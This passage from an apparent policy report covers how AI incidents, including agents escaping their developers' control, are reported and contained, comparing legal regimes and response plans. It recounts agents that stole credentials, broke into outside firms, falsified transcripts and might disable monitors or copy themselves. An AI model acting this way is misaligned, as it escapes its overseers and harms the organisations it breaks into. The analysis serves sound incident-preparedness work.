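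The Medicare break-in would probably lead to an alert. AI caused it, it crossed a border, and it shared a root cause with other escapes, but it did little harm. An assessor who thought OpenAI had lost control of the agent could escalate the incident immediately. But the coding agent in the test led only to an alert, even though nobody had identified its operator, so Gomez and colleagues evidently define lost control strictly.

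### Four faults in the rules

Gomez and colleagues then compared the EU and Californian rules with their criteria and found four faults. The most serious is that the rules mostly require a report only after harm is confirmed. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights on 1 March, the laboratory notices the next day, and someone uses the copy in an attack that kills people on 1 June. California would not require the laboratory to report the theft until June, when a report could prevent almost nothing. The European Code would require a report by 7 March.

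Developers can tell that a model's weights have been stolen, but they can't see what happens on the thief's computers. The victims of an attack may never learn which model caused it. Gomez and colleagues would therefore drop the requirement that harm has already occurred when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. They base this on the health regulations' short list of diseases that countries must report from the first case. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) adds that someone should map in advance who would be able to see each stage of an incident.

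Theft of model weights and escapes by a model onto outside machines should be rare enough for developers to report every case, even if no one has been hurt. The reports can be confidential, so developers would not have to publicize their weaknesses. The 
case for waiting until harm occurs is stronger for suspicious events in general, because reporting all of them might overwhelm the authority. California's lawmakers may also have wanted a duty that smaller firms could understand.

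The rules also apply to each incident separately. If agents from one model broke into 100 companies and did $20 million of damage at each, the total would be $2 billion, but each break-in would fall far below California's $1 billion threshold. By October, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about its agents. DORA, the EU's rules for banks and other financial firms, avoids this problem by requiring firms to add up computer incidents that have the same root cause.

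Some thresholds are too vague to test. A developer deciding whether an AI system has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" would have to list those obligations and check its data for signs of infringement, possibly within days. California's numerical thresholds are clear but so high that a breach with 10,000 victims could fall far below them. DORA's thresholds are lower and easier to measure, and include 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours, effects in two member states and a loss above €100,000.

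Finally, some harm is continuous, so no date marks it as an incident. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of its weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A rule that treated this as an incident would require a report every week. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers instead measure the normal rate and report a change in it, much as banks do with losses from fraud.

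A laboratory could use the same method for minor rule-breaking by agents. If agents overstep their limits in 2% of runs and the laboratory carries out 1,000 runs a week, it should expect about 20 cases a week. If the runs are independent, an alarm set at 34 cases a week would go off by chance about once in eight years, but would have roughly an 85% chance of going off in the first week after the rate doubled. Someone outside the laboratory should approve the starting rate, so that a rate that is already too high doesn't become the accepted standard.

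### Warnings from one government to another

Even a perfect report to California would not settle who contacts the other country. The Medicare case involved two close allies, an English-speaking company and a government with its own AI Safety Institute, yet the warning still went through a channel designed for members of the public to report bugs.

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The two governments planned another exchange by November.

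A channel is useful mainly because it lets a government say that an attack was an accident before the other side decides it was deliberate. If an agent escaped from an American laboratory and began to break into Chinese banks, Chinese investigators would find an attack in progress that used American software and servers. Washington would be more likely to be believed if it explained quickly, since an explanation that came only after China had traced the agent would look like an excuse.

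The Cold War offers a precedent for mandatory reporting. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Because the agreement covered unexplained incidents, neither government could wait until it had found the cause before reporting one. An AI agreement could use similar wording for an agent that has left its developer's machines.

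An emergency line helps only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Ministers may refuse calls to show displeasure. Technical staff with a fixed form, a common vocabulary and a monthly test call would be less likely to do this, and they could immediately pass on what the victim needs, such as the addresses the agent is using and the credentials it has stolen.

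A government that reports its agent's escape to a rival also reveals something about what that agent can do. It could therefore limit its first message to the systems at risk and the steps that would protect them, and leave out how the model acquired its abilities.

An arrangement between two governments can't cover everyone their laboratories might harm. The nuclear convention solves this by having every member state keep a contact point that answers at any hour. Australia would probably have gained more from a telephone number like that than from a new definition of "serious incident". The G20, which includes both the United States and China, could be a practical place to agree on a similar list of contacts for AI when Britain presides over it in 2027.

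### Which rules would bind a laboratory that several states own

A laboratory founded by several states under a treaty, as CERN was, would normally be an international organisation. Founders usually grant such a body immunity from lawsuits and make its buildings and archives inviolable, so the host country's police and inspectors can't enter or read its files without permission. Immunity usually prevents a state from enforcing its law but doesn't cancel the law. The laboratory might therefore have a legal duty to report incidents, while no regulator could demand the logs that would show whether it had done so.

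California's law covers a "person" who trains a frontier model. It is uncertain whether this includes an organisation of foreign states, and California could have trouble collecting a fine from one. The law places extra duties on large developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but a laboratory funded by governments might argue that it doesn't have that much revenue.

In 2019, the US Supreme Court narrowed the immunity of international organisations to that of foreign governments, which people can sue over some commercial activities. Indian villagers had sued the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group, over a power plant it had helped to fund. The villagers still lost, because lower courts found that the relevant conduct had mostly taken place in India. A laboratory that sold access to its models in the United States would have less protection than one that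 only did research.

The European Union's AI Act defines providers to include public authorities and other bodies as well as companies. But it exempts models built solely for scientific research, and mostly exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A joint laboratory that did not release its most dangerous models might therefore have no duty to report an accident with them. If it published the weights, the Act would probably apply, unless the laboratory's founding treaty exempted it.

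EFAI's seven founders could avoid the problem of immunity by setting it up as an ordinary company or a European Research Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form for facilities that several countries share. A consortium gets some tax exemptions but stays under EU law and the law of its host country.

**The American practices** are voluntary, so immunity makes no difference. The laboratory could adopt them on its first day, and its founders could make them compulsory for staff in its internal rules.

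Founders can also use the treaty to give up part of the laboratory's immunity. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France, belongs to China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. It has the usual privileges of an international organisation, but under Article 14 of its founding agreement it must follow French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing and the environment. In January 2022 the French nuclear regulator refused to let ITER proceed with a major step in assembling the reactor until it supplied more evidence on safety, including radiation protection.

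CERN, which straddles the border between France and Switzerland, has a looser arrangement. Under an agreement it signed with both countries in 2010, their regulators examine its radiation safety together.

The ITER example shows that rival powers can accept one country's inspectors in a laboratory they own together. This arrangement is harder to copy for AI, because the host learns little from a nuclear safety file that it could use against the other members, while a report on a dangerous model describes a strategic asset. An American or Chinese member would be unlikely to let a French regulator read such a report first. The treaty could require the laboratory to send every incident report to all members and the host's regulator at the same time, and to warn any outside victim directly without waiting for the members to agree.

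The host would have duties of its own in any case. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, although the court did not find that Albania had laid them. A state could face a similar claim if it knew that an AI agent was attacking other countries from a data centre on its soil and did not warn them, whether or not the laboratory is immune. But a laboratory with inviolable archives could prevent its host from learning of the attack, and so from warning anyone.

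Immunity protects the organisation, so the organisation can waive it, and in many organisations the director decides whether to do so. That would be a poor arrangement after an escape, because the logs may contain something embarrassing to the director. The founders could give the decision to an inspector whom the director can't dismiss, or grant investigators access in the treaty, so that no waiver is needed.

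## Response plans for an AI system that is out of its developer's control

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model behind them was apparently still running on OpenAI's own computers, where staff could stop it. An agent that had copied its weights to machines elsewhere would be much harder to stop. Halting runs and revoking passwords inside the laboratory would not affect the outside copies, and the laboratory would need help from companies and governments that it can't command. No developer has publicly reported such an escape, so the plans for one are based on analogies, exercises and reasoning about what an AI system needs to keep running.

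### Four plans with different starting points

The earliest of the main plans is RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). It found that no clear threshold exists for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly, and that governments consider making incident reports compulsory. It also warns that firewalls and other ordinary defences may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

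*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the evaluator Apollo Research, grades incidents by their severity and persistence. A "deviation" does limited harm, "bounded" loss of control is severe, but people could still end it, and "strict" loss of control is permanent. The playbook's most practical advice is to limit where people use an AI system, what tools and resources it can reach, and what it may do without permission. A laboratory can set these limits without knowing whether the model has harmful goals.

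The Institute for Security and Technology borrowed its method from intelligence agencies, which keep lists of signs that a threat is growing. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, attempts to avoid shutdown, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a goal the developer did not intend, and gradual change in behaviour. It reports that researchers or users have already observed all seven.

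*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the fullest account of what to do after an AI system escapes its developer's control. It covers only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

| Plan | Main contribution | Main gap for an escaped system |
|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | Recommendations for detection, escalation and containment | No agreed threshold for declaring an emergency |
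| *The Loss of Control Playbook* | Degrees of severity, and limits on what a system can reach | Its limits work best before the escape |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Seven warning signs and a scale of warning levels | Later publications are to supply the remedies |
| Gruetzemacher | Types of containment matched to the incident | Leaves out detection and verification |

The plans mostly complement one another, but a laboratory would have to combine them itself. A laboratory that adopted only Gruetzemacher's plan would have procedures for a catastrophe but none for the weeks of warning that might come before it.

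### Reading the warning signs

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sort the evidence into levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents among systems in ordinary use, and level 3 requires a consistent pattern across several uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, at least three signs in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, the means of control have failed and corrections no longer work.

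The break-in at Hugging Face, five months after the scale was published, is hard to rate on it. The agents were taking a test, which suggests level 1. But they also stole credentials, falsified parts of their transcripts and harmed a real company, actions closer to level 4. A joint laboratory that used the scale should rate an incident by where its effects occur, so that a test stops counting as "research" once an agent reaches an outsider's computer.

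The laboratory would also need to specify what each level requires. For example, at level 2 the laboratory might have to warn cloud companies, and at level 4 every member state might have to put its response team on duty. Participants in European exercises wanted governments to agree on escalation thresholds before a crisis, according to RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

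### Circuit-breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher classifies the incidents that people could still end as either accidental or adversarial losses of control. An accidental loss results from how AI systems interact or how much society depends on them, without any system trying to escape. For example, trading agents owned by different banks might react to one another so quickly that prices collapse before anyone can intervene. In an adversarial loss, an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to control it.

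He recommends circuit-breakers for accidental incidents, because the trouble should stop once the systems can no longer affect one another. People set a limit in advance, and a mechanism disconnects the systems if they pass it. Reactors shut down automatically in a similar way, and American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes after a 7% fall in share prices. Nobody has to find the cause before the systems are disconnected, and people can reconnect them quickly.

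An adversary could learn the limit and stay just below it, or wait for the reset. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends escalation for adversarial incidents, an idea he takes from nuclear strategy. Responders start with the mildest measure that might work and move to harsher ones if it fails. Each step must be approved by a more senior official than the last, because the later ones could do great harm to the public. Each measure stays in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

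Circuit-breakers can also make an accidental crisis worse. China introduced one for its stock market in January 2016, and it closed the market twice within four days. Investors seem to have sold faster because they feared being unable to sell later. Regulators suspended the mechanism that week.

The division fits some cases badly. Gruetzemacher counts gradual dependence on AI as accidental, but if hospitals and power companies slowly lose the staff who could work without it, there is no moment when a circuit-breaker should trip. Responders may also be unable to tell which kind of incident they face. OpenAI's agents organised themselves without instructions, which looks accidental, yet some tampered with records. Gruetzemacher accepts that the two kinds can overlap, but he doesn't explain how to distinguish them during an incident.

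A laboratory could initially treat every incident as adversarial. An automatic breaker would disconnect the affected data centre, and a named official would have to approve reconnecting it. This approach is affordable for one building but would be very expensive for a country.

### Three classes of severity

Gruetzemacher also sorts incidents by how much infrastructure responders would have to restrict:

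| Class | Extent of the response | Accidental incident | Adversarial incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolation, human approval of some actions | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency orders from regulators, separation of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an international response |
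| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and industry, despite catastrophic harm |

A class 0 incident can still be serious, because an agent in one data centre might release damaging malware that keeps spreading after staff stop the agent. Gruetzemacher thinks circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable for class 2 incidents, because a false alarm could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people.

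He expects few incidents between class 0 and a much wider response, since a system that has reached a second data centre has probably reached many. The best time to act is therefore the short period when an escaped system still depends on a few machines that responders can identify. If it starts with ten copies, their number doubles every six hours, and it can find enough computers, there will be 160 copies after one day and about 41,000 after three, so a three-day approval process would be far too slow.

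The founders of a joint laboratory could shorten the process by approving the class 0 measures, and perhaps the mildest class 1 measures, in the treaty. The duty officer could then ask a cloud company to suspend particular machines without waiting for ministers. Only measures affecting hospitals, banks or the general public would need a new political decision.

### Removing the threat

Containment stops an AI system from acting or spreading, but copies of it may survive. If responders destroy 99.9% of the 41,000 copies in the example, 41 remain. Once the networks are back, those 41 could grow to 41,000 again in two and a half days. Gruetzemacher therefore wants responders to remove the threat before they lift the restrictions.

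After an accidental incident, removing the agents might only require shutting down the mechanism they used to coordinate. An adversarial system might leave dormant copies that restart when conditions improve, or try to persuade people to let it out. OpenAI had a small version of this problem on 19 July, when agents used material that earlier agents had left on a server to regain control of it.

Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a "safe mode", with limited functions, until checks are complete. The surest method would be to replace the affected equipment or leave it disconnected permanently, but he doubts that governments would do this unless the damage was already enormous. They would also be under strong pressure to reconnect early, because every extra day of containment would disrupt supplies and services. The official who certifies that the threat has gone should therefore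 not work for the agency that bears the losses from the delay.

### Shutting down much of the internet

If an AI system had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe, a government might consider much more drastic measures. In another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three such measures that the United States might in theory carry out quickly and alone, and concluded that none was likely to be reliable.

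The most destructive plan is to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere, so that the electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. As a rough illustration, Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take about 150 explosions. Buildings would shield many of the computers, but the pulses could wreck power supplies that people need to survive. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

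A global internet shutdown would be less violent but extremely difficult. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables in service or planned, as well as satellites and private connections. Vermeer thinks nobody could physically disconnect all of it in time to matter. Disrupting its addressing and routing systems might be more feasible, but a capable AI could probably find ways around the damage. Even a successful shutdown would only slow or contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

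Vermeer's last option is to send other AI programs after the escaped one, either to compete with it for computing power or to find and delete it. This would do less damage to society than the other options and seems more promising to him. But no such tool has been shown to work, and a program powerful enough to succeed might itself escape control.

Vermeer left out local measures, such as isolating one network or cutting power to a data centre, so his findings provide little evidence against the first steps a laboratory would take. They are strong evidence against relying on a global shutdown if those steps fail. He stresses prevention and plans that governments agree on before a crisis.

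### China's four stages

China can apply its existing general emergency system to AI. Its Emergency Response Law divides emergency work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In February 2025, the national emergency plan listed AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, as dangers that need monitoring and prevention.

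In September 2025 TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services. The guidelines follow the same four stages and define ten incident categories and four severity levels. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) argues that current Chinese measures mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes is underdeveloped.

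They propose tying the first two stages to capability thresholds. For the prevention stage, each developer would publish the tests it will run, the abilities it would count as dangerous and the safeguards it would add if a system showed those abilities. For the monitoring stage, it would run the tests at set intervals. Chinese regulators would make both the publication and the testing compulsory. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI have already drafted a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

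The proposal would give regulators earlier warning, but it would do much less once a system had escaped. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this focus by comparing their work to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. A regulator would also need to see the test results. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing what it found.

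For a joint laboratory with Chinese and Western members, the four stages would be a convenient outline, because they closely match the usual division into preparation, detection, response and recovery. The members would find it harder to agree on who may declare that a threshold has been crossed, since this could stop a project they had all invested in.

### What a laboratory could do and what it would have to ask for

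A laboratory can stop its own runs, but it has no authority over a computer in someone else's data centre. Once copies are outside, the work divides roughly like this:

| Who | What they could do |
|---|---|
| The laboratory | Identify the model, describe its abilities, and test countermeasures on a contained copy |
| Cloud companies | Search rented machines, suspend accounts, and preserve evidence |
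| Network operators | Block particular connections, and isolate affected networks |
| States | Order uncooperative companies to act, restrict power or networks, warn the public, and ask other governments for help |

The laboratory could probably help most by sharing what it knows about the model. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example of theft would need at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to run, or seven if someone compressed it to a quarter of its size. Responders could start with the data centres that have such chips, although a system might spread itself over many weaker machines and run very slowly.

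Cloud companies could suspend machines within minutes if they trusted the request. The laboratory should agree with them in advance on a contact, a way to verify messages and the evidence they would need. They should also settle who pays a customer whose machines are suspended by mistake, because a company that fears being sued will probably wait for a court order.

Gruetzemacher thinks a country could manage a widely distributed AI system only if other countries cooperated or if it violated their sovereignty. Each member country of a joint laboratory could name an authority that can order a shutdown on its territory at any hour. This would not cover non-member countries, where a capable system might be more likely to hide. Many countries also seem poorly prepared. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30%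 had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in cross-border exercises.

A complete treaty might take years. Chatham House suggests that international institutions prepare agreements in advance for particular kinds of crisis, which states could adopt quickly when one occurs. The laboratory's members could draft such an agreement for an escaped agent, with blanks for the agent's name, the affected networks and the help members need.

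### What the exercises found

The most detailed public exercise on a loss of control took place at RAND in 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes its four two-hour sessions, in which 50 participants played senior American officials. About a third were current or former government principals or staff, and most of the rest were analysts.

The game began with a cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted vehicles, robots, water and power. Participants did not know who was responsible. One week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading around the world.

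Participants' first decisions depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to deter China if it had attacked, but wanted its help to lock down networks if an AI system had escaped, and they could hardly do both at once. Some measures made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting critical infrastructure. A joint laboratory could reduce the confusion by quickly telling every government if one of its models might be responsible.

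Participants found that the government had no adequate response plan and little ability to shut down selected systems. They did not know which infrastructure was most at risk or how to disconnect it safely, and they would have depended on private companies for much of their expertise. In one session, participants noted that the agents might have compromised the telephones and networks that officials needed to organise a response. All four groups wanted cooperation with China. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments announced in September 2026 could help, if someone has tested it.

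Other exercises have been narrower or less fully reported. The Institute for Security and Technology held two exercises that included elements of a loss of control and found that policymakers did not understand the possible consequences well. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* reports that participants in a game about AI-assisted biological threats most wanted better disease surveillance and early warning.

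These were discussions, so they show which questions officials would ask but not whether a shutdown would work. A joint laboratory could learn more by placing a harmless program on rented computers in several member states and asking the duty officers to find and stop it. The main result would be the time until the last copy stopped. At least one drill should take place without the laboratory's usual network.

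### When a shutdown does more harm than the incident

The strongest reason to doubt these plans is that responders could cause the catastrophe themselves. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total. Airlines still cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. A deliberate shutdown of national networks would affect far more people.

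Gruetzemacher proposes using a class of containment only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the containment would do. This is a sensible starting point, but it leaves out the chances that the alarm is false and that the shutdown fails. Suppose an escaped agent would cause $100 billion of damage, and a regional shutdown would cost $10 billion and have a 60% chance of stopping it. On average, the shutdown is worth its cost if the alarm has more than a 17% chance of being real. If the shutdown had only a 10% chance of working, it would break even only if the alarm were certain to be real.

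The figures are invented, but the comparison supports acting quickly on small measures and much more cautiously on large ones. Suspending ten rented machines by mistake does little harm, and people can reverse it within the hour. Cutting a country's power by mistake would do far more harm, and Vermeer's doubts suggest that the most extreme measures might not stop the system.

If backup power, food stocks and paper procedures in hospitals reduced the cost of the shutdown in the example to $2 billion, the shutdown would be worthwhile at a 4% chance that the alarm was real. Gruetzemacher argues that such preparation would also make leaders more willing to act and might deter an AI system from attempting a takeover. The deterrent effect is speculative, but the backups would also help in storms and ordinary cyberattacks.

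He calls for much more work before anyone could put the framework into practice. Agreement among the plans is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the field is small. Gruetzemacher, for example, reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and builds on RAND's work.

Shutdown controls create their own danger, because an attacker or an escaped agent might use them. Gruetzemacher wants a damaged circuit-breaker to leave systems disconnected, so someone could cause a shutdown by damaging the breaker. That risk is acceptable for a data centre that tests dangerous models, but on a power grid it could let an attacker cause a blackout.

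## How the nuclear, health and AI procedures compare

The procedures of nuclear plants, health authorities and AI developers are easier to compare when applied to the same hypothetical incident at a joint laboratory. At 22:10 on a Friday, AI agents in a hacking test escape their sandbox and enter the network of a partner university in another member state. A monitoring tool sends an alert that nobody reads. Over the weekend, the agents copy research files and collect passwords, including one for a company's server in a country outside the project. At 15:00 on Sunday, almost 41 hours after the escape, the university's network administrator notices strange logins and calls the laboratory, which stops the run within the hour. Nobody is hurt, and nobody knows yet whether the agents used the company's password.

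### One weekend under three sets of rules

In the table, the first hour, the first day and the third day are counted from the telephone call. The nuclear row combines the American rules for nuclear plants with the convention on early notification.

| Rules | By 16:00 on Sunday | By 15:00 on Monday | By 15:00 on Wednesday | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-style | The laboratory declares an emergency and warns the owners of threatened networks | It has told the regulator, and the host state notifies other states "forthwith" | The host state keeps sending new information | The shift manager, then a larger emergency team; the host state for notices abroad |
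| WHO-style | No deadline | The university's government reports what it has found | The host state has assessed the event and notified the international organisation | The host state; the head of the organisation decides whether to declare an emergency |
| AI rules, including New York's from January 2027 | No deadline | The laboratory tells the police or a similar authority, but only if lives are in danger | It reports to New York, if the event qualifies | The laboratory's managers |

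The nuclear deadlines would have expired on Friday night, because they run from the alarm even if nobody reads it. The shift manager would have had until 22:25 to declare an emergency and until 22:40 to warn the university. By the time the administrator called, the laboratory would have been in breach for more than 40 hours. But the nuclear procedure works only if the laboratory lists an outside connection as an emergency action level and keeps someone on shift to read the alarms.

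The WHO-style rules are slow when they depend on the host state. It would have to notify the organisation of the escape, which is unusual and could spread to other countries, but it has up to three days to do so. The process can be faster if the university's government reports the escape. If it does so by Monday afternoon and the organisation immediately asks the host to verify the report, the host must answer by Tuesday afternoon, a day before its own notification is due.

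Under the AI rules, the laboratory might not have to tell anyone. Californian officials said that the break-in at Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The invented incident does less harm than that break-in. New York's law covers largely the same events. It gives developers 72 hours to report, starting when they determine that an incident has happened or know facts that make this reasonable to believe, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A lawyer could argue that the laboratory had those facts on Friday, when its own tool raised the alarm, which would make the deadline 22:10 on Monday.

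The European rules are harder to predict. GovAI reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act made that incident reportable but may not cover future ones. If the invented incident counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the voluntary Code of Practice would give the laboratory five days to report it, until Friday afternoon.

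Libnanews reports that EFAI will put its research in a non-profit European company owned by a consortium of states. That legal form is unlikely to give the laboratory the immunity of a treaty organisation.

Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out, and that governments are demanding change. In the invented incident, the laboratory's managers would have the same choice, and they would also have the most to lose from a report.

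### Verification and the price of honesty

The next table compares the procedures more broadly. It includes the American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, which have a lower threshold for reporting than the others.

| | Nuclear plants | Pathogen laboratories | WHO members | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Plant instruments, or radiation measured abroad | A spill, a sick worker or a missing vial | Clinics, news reports or another government | Logs and monitors, or a victim's complaint |
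| Trigger | A reading past a set level | Any exposure, escape, loss or theft | A listed disease, or two yes answers out of four | Mostly confirmed harm |
| Authority to stop | Automatic systems, the operators and the regulator | The laboratory, and regulators who can suspend its registration | Each government on its own territory | The developer |
| Deadline | 15 minutes to declare, 15 more to warn local authorities; "forthwith" abroad | Immediately | 48 hours to assess, 24 more to notify | 72 hours in New York, up to 15 days in California and under the EU Code |
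| Outside verification | National inspectors, but no right of entry under the notification convention | Inspections, some of them unannounced | Questions to the government, but no visit without its consent | Mostly evaluators whom the developer chooses |
| Drills | Regular international exercises | Rehearsals for torn suits and collapsed colleagues | Voluntary exercises, and reviews after outbreaks | Discussions among officials, and attacks on the developer's own sandboxes |
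| Penalty for reporting | A costly shutdown and public alarm | Possible fines or suspension | Travel and trade restrictions | Bad publicity, pauses and investigations |

The AI rules are weakest on verification. GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent outside investigation after an incident. The investigations of 2026 were voluntary and limited, and they left important questions unanswered. A regulator that receives only the developer's account can check it for consistency but cannot tell whether anything is missing.

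Every system in the table puts those who report honestly at some disadvantage, and fines for silence may not be enough to outweigh this. Suppose a report leads to a pause that costs a laboratory $20 million. If the laboratory stays silent and someone finds out, it suffers the same pause and pays a fine. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Infobae. With a $3 million fine, silence is cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above 87%. If that chance were 50%, the fine would have to exceed $20 million to make reporting cheaper. Managers also care about their reputations and about the victims, but the law should not rely on that.

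Australia is about to face this problem. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would require frontier AI companies to report incidents rapidly, with "significant penalties" for breaking the rules. The law firm Piper Alderman notes in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the announcement does not limit how officials may use what a company reports. A government review of the Medicare break-in recommended exploring protections for reports of incidents and near misses, and considering a new offence of failing to prevent harm. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, the offence could apply to developers whose model did harm if they had not taken reasonable measures.

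Each idea is defensible, but if Australia adopted the offence without the protections, a company's prompt report could be used as evidence against it. American aviation has a compromise under which pilots who report their own unintentional violations within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though crimes and accidents don't qualify.

### Applying 7-1-7 to the incidents of 2026

The table below applies the 7-1-7 target for outbreaks to six AI incidents. A warning to either the victim or a public authority counts as notification.

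| Incident | Detected within seven days | Notified within one day | First response within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | No, about nine days | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's agent at the Medicare portal | No, six to eight weeks | No, at least 29 days | Unclear |
| Anthropic's earliest break-in | No, about three months | Unclear | Unclear |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | No, 72 days | Unclear | Unclear |
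| Intrusion in New South Wales | Probably | Unclear, but within two days | Unclear |
| OpenAI's escape of 20 September | Yes, apparently the same day | Unclear | Yes |

Detection was the most common failure. Four of the six cases missed the first target, and the two that probably met it came after OpenAI had improved its monitoring. Six cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but the table suggests that setting a shorter reporting deadline would have helped less than searching the logs faster.

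The target is also much too slow for an escaped agent. The invented incident would probably meet all three parts, since the laboratory learned of the escape within two days, could warn everyone at risk that evening and stopped the run within an hour. Yet the agents were free for a whole weekend. Even a seven-hour detection target would have been too slow to stop OpenAI's agents from gaining administrator access at Hugging Face.

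An agent that copies itself makes the problem worse. If ten copies doubled every six hours, they would double 28 times in seven days and reach about 2.7 billion. The agent would run out of suitable computers long before that, but by then responders would have lost the chance to stop it while it was on only a few machines.

A seven-day detection target for capability jumps would be stricter than most current practice. With monthly tests, a new ability can go undetected for up to 40 days. A laboratory could guarantee detection within a week by running a three-day test every four days, provided the tests catch the ability. This would be expensive, so it would probably set different targets for different kinds of emergency.

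### Where the nuclear and health analogies fail

Outsiders can measure radiation and infection without anyone's permission, as Sweden did when it detected the Chernobyl accident. A copied model on a disconnected disk gives off nothing that outsiders can measure. An active agent does leave traces on other people's computers, but the owners may not recognise them. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that two of the companies that Anthropic's models broke into learned of the break-ins from Anthropic.

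Anthropic found its three cases by examining more than 141,000 test runs. If each case involved a single run, an inspector who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of them. Inspectors would need to search complete records automatically, which requires much more access than measuring radiation at a border with a Geiger counter.

Chatham House suggests that outsiders monitor AI systems' behaviour through their public interfaces, as financial regulators look for odd patterns in a market. It accepts that this would not be enough. The method could reveal a change in a public chatbot, but not an agent that escaped from an internal test or a stolen copy on a private machine.

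AI emergencies can also spread faster than nuclear or health ones, because software can reach another continent in seconds, while radioactive material drifts with the wind and a virus needs time to incubate. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026). Some British hospital trusts shut down their systems because they had not received central advice early enough. That evening an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a domain name. WannaCry was too simple a program to respond, but an AI agent might have changed its own code.

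Defenders can also act quickly. A software company can send out a repair within hours of finding a flaw, while a vaccine takes months to develop. A laboratory that can stop an agent's access to one vulnerable program might therefore contain an incident faster than any health authority could, but only if the victims install the repair promptly.

Faulty instruments can mislead reactor operators, as a gauge did at Fukushima, but AI agents could deliberately disable the tools that monitor them. In the invented incident, the nuclear-style rules depend on the tool that raised the alarm at 22:10. If the agents had disabled it first, no deadline would have started, and Sunday's telephone call would still have been the first signal anyone received. Extra sensors help less than they do in a reactor, because an agent that can change one log may be able to change every log on the same network.

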